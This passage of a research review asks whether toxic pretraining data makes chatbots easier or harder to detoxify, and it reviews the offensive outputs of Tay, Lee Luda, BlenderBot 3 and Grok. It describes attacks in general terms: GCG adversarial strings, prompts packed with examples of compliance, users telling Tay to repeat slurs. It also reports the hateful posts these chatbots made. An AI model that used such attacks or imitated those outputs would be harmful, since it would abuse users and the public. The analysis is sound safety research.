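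The DPO result is probably more relevant to current chatbots, because DPO changes the model itself and developers use it widely. After DPO, the 4chan model did better on both collections at almost the same loss. Its advantage was much smaller after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and answers, with ToxiGen scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. It rose with larger shares but stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

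They describe their results as "a definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic data. That claim is too strong, because the models are small, each mixture had only two training runs, and they measured toxicity only with Perspective. 4chan posts also differ from C4 in being short, informal and conversational. A model trained on C4 and polite forum posts would have shown whether the toxicity itself made the difference.

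Anyone who downloads the 4chan model and runs it without steering gets the more toxic version, so adding toxic text makes most sense for a developer who controls the finished system.

### Why toxicity might become easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space of activations, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medicine, then steering away from toxicity also disturbs what the model writes about medicine. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

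$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another one or points exactly the opposite way.

The researchers first tested this on a tiny transformer that had to store 12 artificial sequences in four dimensions. When one group of sequences was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added more examples of that group, its entanglement fell towards about 0.8, the average for the other sequences. By analogy, a model that sees little toxic text may store toxicity in a direction shared with more common concepts.

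To look for a similar effect in OLMo-1B, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to distinguish toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. Each probe used one attention head, a small component of a transformer layer. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the clean model. The 4chan model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters more for steering because steering changed only 30 heads.

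This shows that toxicity was somewhat easier to detect inside the 4chan model, but not that it overlapped less with other concepts. Li and colleagues measured that overlap only in the tiny transformer. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged the rest of its writing less. Instead, medium and strong steering each raised its loss about twice as much as the clean model's. The same nominal strength may have moved the 4chan model's activations further, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about entanglement.

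Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly when the model had seen harmful text marked with a special tag from the start of pretraining. Without the tags, starting early improved this separation only slightly. Explicit labels may therefore improve a model's internal representation of toxicity more than exposure alone.

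### The attack on 200 prompts

Li and colleagues also tested whether toxic pretraining data makes a model harder to attack. They used GCG, a search method that needs access to the model's parameters and looks for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a request. They took 200 requests from AdvBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and recorded the attack success rate:

| Pretraining data | No steering | Strong steering |
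|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10% 4chan | 82% | 38.5% |

Steering clearly helped both models. The evidence that 4chan text helped is much weaker. The steered models gave way on 92 and 77 of the 200 requests, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. If one treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \times 0.54 + 0.385 \times 0.615}{200}} \approx 0.049$$

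or 4.9 points. The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large roughly 13% of the time. If both models received the same 200 requests, comparing them request by request could give a more precise answer, but the paper reports only the totals.

Strong steering also left the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text. It may have failed to produce some harmful answers because it had trouble writing coherently.

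The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, not abusive language, so even a clear difference between the models would not have shown which was more likely to respond abusively to provocation.

### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared filtering out harmful material with several ways of keeping it in an altered form. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, and used language models and a classifier to rate how harmful each page was, from 0 to 5. They used the model Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 so that the text explained what was wrong with the content. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why such pictures exist.

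The researchers turned the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. The requests covered harassment, discrimination, hacking, fraud and other harms. They also rewrote these dialogues as short moral lessons and inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text. When the finished model writes, it generates several possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

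All the models then had the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems to test whether the safety training would last. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with afterwards:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
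| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added, and avoided when writing | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that training only on safe text increases risk because the model never learns how to respond to harmful text. Their evidence is a rise of five points, which would need about 770 independent requests per model to reach two standard errors. A second training run might also give a somewhat different result. The filter was strict enough to remove even pages with a score of 1, so the result may not apply to a developer who removes only the worst text.

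The evidence for training on examples of good responses is better. The rate fell with each addition, and by a large amount overall. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that replacement replies made BlenderBot safer in automatic tests. The fall is also less surprising than the result for filtering, because the refusals in the training data closely resemble the behaviour that scores well on the test.

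Teaching the tag only after pretraining was much less effective. After fine-tuning on mathematics, a model that had learned the tag late complied with about 30% of the requests, while the model that had learned it in pretraining complied with about 8%.

Sam and colleagues ran a follow-up with models of the same size. Five of the original researchers wrote it, so it isn't an independent replication. They varied how much of pretraining used only safe text before they added the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons. Before any later training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding, and those given the other material after 20% or 60% of the data were the safest. None of these models trained on unfiltered pages, so the study doesn't test whether filtering is worse than doing nothing. The timing made no noticeable difference against GCG under ordinary decoding.

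Other recent studies differ on whether rewriting toxic text works better than deleting it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) examined very small models and a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Rewriting those sentences reduced the models' social bias surprisingly little, while deleting them reduced it significantly but slightly worsened performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences had a similar effect on performance but reduced bias less, so the difference was due to the toxic content. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting toxic training text substantially reduced model toxicity and largely preserved the text's meaning. These studies measured different outcomes, and a model that complies with fewer harmful requests is not necessarily less biased or less rude.

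### Dangerous knowledge and offensive manner

Filtering has had more lasting effects on specialist knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

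They contrast this with toxicity, citing Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues. They also tested models from *Safety Pretraining*. On average, versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful requests and answers. These versions were particularly vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

*Deep Ignorance* speculates that the difference comes from what the filter removes. On this account, scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees them can't easily reconstruct it. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities, or general ways of behaving, that require no precise knowledge. If this is right, a model trained on filtered data can still assemble insults from common words, as DEAM's edits could turn a remark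 about a dog into "My sister is filthy".

If this is right, a model should remain fairly toxic after developers remove openly toxic text from its training data. Li and colleagues' clean model did, scoring 84% as high on ToxiGen as the model trained with 10% 4chan text, and 68% as high on RealToxicityPrompts. But C4's blocklist doesn't remove politely worded contempt, so the clean model may simply have learned offensive language from the pages that remained.

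If the idea is right, a filtered model will also relearn offensive language quickly. The fine-tuning tests on Maini and colleagues' models fit this, but they measured compliance with harmful requests. To test it directly, researchers could pretrain models with and without a toxicity filter, fine-tune both on increasing numbers of abusive replies, and count how many examples each needed before it became abusive.

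Some kinds of offence depend on knowledge. A model can't use a slur it has never seen unless the user supplies it, and it also has to learn coded insults and stereotypes from somewhere. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model did worst at detecting disguised hate, which suggests that it lacked some of this knowledge. Filtering might therefore have a lasting effect on slurs and coded hate but not on plain contempt. An experiment that combines them in one toxicity score could not show this difference.

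Another possible explanation is that toxicity filters miss more of their target than filters for biological threats do. Text about biological threats contains rare technical terms, which many insults lack, and the researchers deliberately removed too much, about 8% of pretraining documents, to avoid missing any. Researchers could test this explanation by letting through biological text at the rate at which toxicity filters miss abuse, then checking whether the model still lacked the knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that filtering medical text can work despite labelling errors if the model has enough pretraining compute. This is some evidence that imperfect filters are not the whole explanation, though the errors in that study may be less systematic than a toxicity filter's failure to detect polite contempt.

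Rathi and Radford also found that models trained without medical text could still be aligned in that domain, meaning later training could shape how they handle medical subjects. A model may therefore be able to learn how to respond to a subject without detailed knowledge of it. This is some evidence that a chatbot can learn to respond well to abuse without seeing a lot of it in pretraining, but medicine and abuse may differ in this respect too.

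Filtering is less effective when the prompt supplies the missing material. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous biological information that appeared in the prompt. This weakness probably matters more for offensive replies than for biology, because hostile users already type insults that a chatbot can repeat or endorse, while an adversary would have to find the biological information first.

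### Learning from abuse without imitating it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a way to keep toxic text in the training data without teaching the model to write it. Normally, a model learns to predict every token it reads, including the insults. Their method treats toxic tokens differently. If $T$ is the set of tokens in sentences that a classifier marks as toxic, the training program minimises

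$$L = -\sum_{i \notin T} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \sum_{i \in T} f(x_i)$$

where $x_{<i}$ is all the text before token $x_i$. In the masked version, $f$ is zero, so the model gains nothing by predicting a toxic token. In the unlikelihood version, $f$ is $\log(1 - P(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which penalises the model for giving a toxic token a high probability.

The model still reads the toxic tokens in both versions. If a forum thread contains "You're an idiot" followed by "Please keep it civil", the model doesn't learn to write the insult, but it learns to predict the reply with the insult in its context. To do this well, it has to represent what the insult means.

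Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B during the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. They compared the results with a model trained to predict all the same text in the normal way. With either version of the method, probes recognised toxic comments better, and the text the models wrote was much less toxic. The original OLMo, which saw none of these documents, wrote text that was the least toxic but was the worst at recognising toxicity, so the method seems to limit the increase in toxicity without fully preventing it. The method's advantages persisted after instruction training.

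A model trained only on the non-toxic sentences from the Reddit documents was no better at recognising toxicity than the original model. This suggests that toxicity may have been easier to detect in Li and colleagues' 4chan model because of 4chan's toxic content rather than its informal style. It doesn't show that the content also made toxicity easier to remove.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues gives indirect evidence about copying. They fine-tuned OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the tokens to avoid. When asked about these authors, the original OLMo used their names in 57.5% of its answers, because it copied them from the questions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 34.3%, the masked version to 4.1% and the unlikelihood version to 1.5%. The masked and unlikelihood models still answered about a fifth of the questions fully correctly, compared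 with 28.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% for the original.

So a model can copy words that never appeared in its training data, as Xu and colleagues feared would happen with insults. Training can greatly reduce this copying without teaching the model to produce those words. But an author's name is much easier to mark than an insult, and if the classifier misses a polite insult, the model learns to write it as it would in ordinary training. The unlikelihood version also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, presumably because it penalised some of the style along with the abuse. Wang and colleagues leave testing against attacks and training from scratch with the method to future work.

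### What survives later training

The last text a model sees in pretraining can affect how well its safety training holds up. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of a partly trained billion-parameter model, each on a different final 500 million tokens. All six then had the same instruction training, which included refusals, followed by DPO. After instruction training, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had ended on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had ended on safety text.

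The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers with criticism of them, so this result also supports training on harmful material with a good response attached. Web text with a different quality filter gave little or no protection, though that filter was not designed to remove toxicity. The safety text also had to come last in training, and its effect almost disappeared when it was a very small fraction of all the training text. A developer training on trillions of tokens would probably need far more than 500 million tokens of safety text.

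Both Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred and rejected answers, for DPO. Li and colleagues' 4chan model was much less toxic after DPO than after ordinary fine-tuning, whereas in Lu and colleagues' study DPO was associated with fewer refusals of harmful requests. The models and the rest of their training differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it is a further reason not to measure offensive talk by compliance with harmful requests.

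Developers can combine filtering with later training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual and other "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining data, then training a separate model on safety and transferring what it learned to the final model. Such a filter may still leave a lot of contemptuous but non-sexual text in the data.

Li and colleagues, Maini and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used models with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and tested them mostly on single prompts. A larger model might learn more from the few abusive passages that a filter misses, or it might learn a general rule about responding to abuse from fewer examples. Conversations are also harder than single prompts, because in the mixture model each hostile turn makes bad behaviour more likely. The closest test of this is in *Deep Ignorance*, where one attack filled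 the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Such a prompt resembles a long conversation in which the assistant has already behaved badly, and the filtered models did particularly badly on it.

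## Offensive replies from deployed chatbots

A chatbot on the public internet has to answer whatever people send it, and it usually has safeguards that research models lack. Four well-known chatbots gave offensive replies in public between 2016 and 2025. The causes differed, and cleaner training data would have helped much more in some cases than in others.

### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. The chatbot imitated a young American woman and was meant to improve through conversation. Within hours it was repeating users' offensive messages, and it later wrote its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Its tweets included racist and antisemitic statements and praise of Hitler. Some users had told it to repeat after them.

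Microsoft deleted the worst tweets from its chatbot Tay, then took it offline after less than 16 hours, according to the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, or about 100 a minute. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability. It also said it had built filters into Tay and stress-tested it before release.

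"Learning from users" can mean here that a chatbot repeats a message on command, which takes the offensive words straight from the input and doesn't require the model to have learned anything. It can also mean that the chatbot writes new abuse after hours of hostile conversation, which it may have learned from those conversations or drawn from its original training data. The number of tweets of each kind is unknown.

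### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, gave its chatbot Lee Luda (also written Iruda) the persona of a 20-year-old student. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained of vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*.

In one exchange reported by Asia Economy, a user asked Lee Luda why it disliked lesbians, and it replied with open disgust. The chatbot may partly have been agreeing with the user, since the question presupposed the dislike, but it also gave reasons that weren't in the question. The critic who posted the exchange acknowledged that the company might not have expected misuse, but argued that it should have filtered out hatred from the start and corrected any bias in the training data.

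That data consisted of private messages. Scatter Lab had collected 9.4 billion conversations on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, from about 600,000 people through two other apps, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Lee Luda's own database was thought to contain 100 million conversations, according to another report in the AI Incident Database.

Scatter Lab closed the service. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of data protection law. The decision concerns the use of personal information, so it doesn't establish why the replies were offensive. A June 2025 judgment in a class action over the same data was under appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

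### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta had fine-tuned it on crowdsourced conversations and given it access to internet search. A safety classifier checked its replies and replaced any it flagged as unsafe with a stock answer. Users also had to promise not to deliberately provoke unsafe replies.

Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, describes how reporters got Meta's BlenderBot 3 to produce antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about the 2020 election within days of its release. Meta responded that all conversational chatbots sometimes mimic or generate offensive remarks. The company added in *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022) that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate.

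In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first 15 weeks. Three crowd workers judged each of roughly 13,000 sampled messages, about half of which came from the chatbot. They rated 1.1% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, about ten times the share that users had flagged.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise:

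| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| User messages rated inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot replies rated inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Chatbot replies flagged by users | 0.10% | 0.10% |

Raters found four times as many inappropriate replies in the adversarial group, but users flagged the same share of replies in both groups. People trying to get an offensive reply presumably don't flag it when they get one.

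Xu and colleagues say that most of the unsafe replies came from adversarial conversations. The published rates imply a share of about 62%, so more than a third came from standard conversations. The split is also somewhat circular if the classifier's flags on the chatbot's own messages counted towards the 5%, because an offensive reply could then cause a conversation to be classed as adversarial.

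The rates look higher per conversation. A standard conversation has about 12 replies and an adversarial one about 13. If every reply within each type carried the same independent risk, about 7% of standard conversations and 28% of adversarial ones would contain an inappropriate reply. Offensive replies probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the true shares lower.

The safety classifier had an F1 score of 51 out of 100 on these conversations, compared with 80 to 94 on four older datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between real users and the crowd workers who produced most of the older data. That is plausible, but the comparison is also biased against the classifier, because it had already blocked the offensive replies it detected and only those it had missed were left in the data.

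As a remedy, the researchers trained a new version on the conversations. In tests of a smaller model on the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 64.2% to 99.6%. Training taught the model to change the subject in varied wording after unsafe messages, and penalised it for doing so in safe conversations. Using a single stock reply was almost as safe, but an automatic rater scored only 39.7% of replies as good, compared with 90.4% for the varied method.

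### Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly replies to users on his social network, X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Musk gave a slightly different explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The two are compatible, since instructions can make a chatbot more willing to follow a hostile user.

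xAI first removed posts by Grok and began blocking hate speech before the chatbot could post it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It later deleted the old instructions, reworked the system and published the new system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation.

In May 2025, Grok denied the Holocaust and repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and made the prompt public. That safeguard was already in place in July, but it did not prevent that month's incident, in which the instructions came in through a different part of the code.

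Outside experts disagreed about how much the instructions explain. Hall, an expert interviewed by Michigan Public, said the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly introduced its next model, Grok 4. She thought a proper fix would probably require retraining, according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. If only the instructions changed, the incident is strong evidence that a few lines of text can make a chatbot abusive without any change to its training data, but if the model also changed, the two causes are hard to separate. The disagreement is unresolved because neither expert had access to xAI's systems.

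### Where cleaner data could have helped

| Chatbot | Likely causes | Could cleaner training data have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Repeating users, and perhaps learning from them | Only by screening users' messages before training on them |
| Lee Luda | Private chats used as training data | Yes, probably a great deal |
| BlenderBot 3 | Hostile users, and material from pretraining or web search | Partly |
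| Grok | Changed instructions, and compliance with hostile users | Probably not much |

The case for curation is strongest for Lee Luda. If the chatbot took its replies from its database, as the retrieval chatbots in earlier experiments did, deleting a hateful message would have prevented that reply. Banning the writers from using profanity could not have worked, because they were chatting privately and did not know they were writing for a chatbot, so Scatter Lab could only have filtered the messages afterwards. If one in a thousand of the 100 million conversations contained something hateful, a filter that caught 99% of those would still have missed about 1,000.

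Cleaning Tay's original data could not have stopped users from adding new abuse. Later experiments on toxicity injection confirmed this weakness. Meta's researchers had a similar problem with BlenderBot 3. When they trained a smaller version on everything users had typed, the share of its replies that the automatic rater scored as good fell from 82.9% to 79.0%. Training on the chatbot's own replies, sorted into good and bad, raised it to 90.4%.

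Of the four chatbots, BlenderBot 3 fits Ghazarian and colleagues' argument most closely, because paid workers wrote much of its fine-tuning data. It still sometimes gave offensive replies in standard conversations. Filtering the pretraining data might have made such replies less common, but not when the chatbot was repeating a web page or agreeing with its user.

Grok's old instructions were part of its input, so filtering the training data would not have removed them. A model trained on less antisemitic material might have had less to draw on. But users can supply such material themselves, and a chatbot instructed to go along with them needs to have learned little of it in training.

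### Rates for current models

Developers publish some test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The most useful figure for everyday conversations comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took a representative set of users' conversations with its previous model, had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that 0.056% of them, or about one in 1,800, might violate its harassment policy. OpenAI expects a lower rate in the finished product because the test left out its other safeguards. It also warns that the method is experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

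OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5 is roughly a tenth of BlenderBot 3's rate in standard conversations, but the two aren't comparable. Human raters judged BlenderBot 3's replies after a safety classifier had removed some, and they counted anything inappropriate. OpenAI tested the model alone, scored its replies automatically and counted only harassment. Its figure may also include harassing messages that users asked GPT-5.5 to write to other people, which are a different problem from a chatbot that insults its user.

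Failures are much more common on difficult prompts. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, which resemble real ones in which earlier models did badly. GPT-5.5 gave acceptable replies in 82.2% of the harassment cases and failed in about 18%, more than 300 times the estimated rate for ordinary use.

The hate scores vary for reasons that have little to do with the models. The table combines the GPT-5.5 card with the May 2026 card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant and an August 2026 update from OpenAI:

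| Model | Published | Acceptable replies to difficult hate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | May | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | August | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | August | 96.5% |

GPT-5.5 Instant went from failing about one prompt in six to failing none. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and test prompts change. It traced GPT-5.5's low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

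The August scores also fit a test with as few as 57 prompts, on which each model failed zero, one or two times. If the test was that small, a model that failed once could have a true failure rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%, and the ranking of the models would mean very little.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest flagship model did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all safety evaluations. On one test that combines text and images, Astra did worse on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Astra also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) much better than earlier models. But the fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the improvement on it isn't direct evidence about insults or hate speech.

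Anthropic's headline figures combine all kinds of harm. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of English requests that violated its policy. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 97.84% for that model. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to its predecessor on such tests. We can't calculate the rate of hateful or harassing replies from these totals, because a model could do very well overall and badly on hate. The figures also measure responses to harmful requests, not insults.

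The developers ran these tests themselves, and outsiders can't repeat the ones that use private conversations.

The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on OpenAI's card, that hateful statements obtained by jailbreak matter little if hateful output is rare in practice. This is reasonable for a private chat, where the person who provoked the reply may be its only reader. It is less convincing for a chatbot that posts in public, like Tay or Grok, because one hostile user can provoke a reply that thousands of other people see.

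### Publicity and missing denominators

News reports are a poor guide to how often chatbots offend. Reporters and users share the worst replies, and a screenshot may leave out the turns that led to them. Even a very low rate can cause a scandal if enough people use the system. If each of Lee Luda's 750,000 users had received 20 replies, and one reply in 100,000 had been hateful, there would have been 150 hateful replies. The real number of replies and the share that were offensive are unknown. Of the four chatbots, only BlenderBot 3 has a usable total for calculating a rate, because Meta collected the conversations for research.

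The explanations also come mostly from the companies responsible, which have a reason to blame hostile users or a coding error instead of their choice of training data.

The record also cannot show how much dataset curation contributes to current models' low rates of offensive replies. OpenAI says it filters harmful material from its training data, but it also trains its models to follow safety policies and adds further safeguards to the finished product. For Astra, it credits improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of replies during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could separate these effects by running its ordinary-conversation test on matched models with and without filtered pretraining data.
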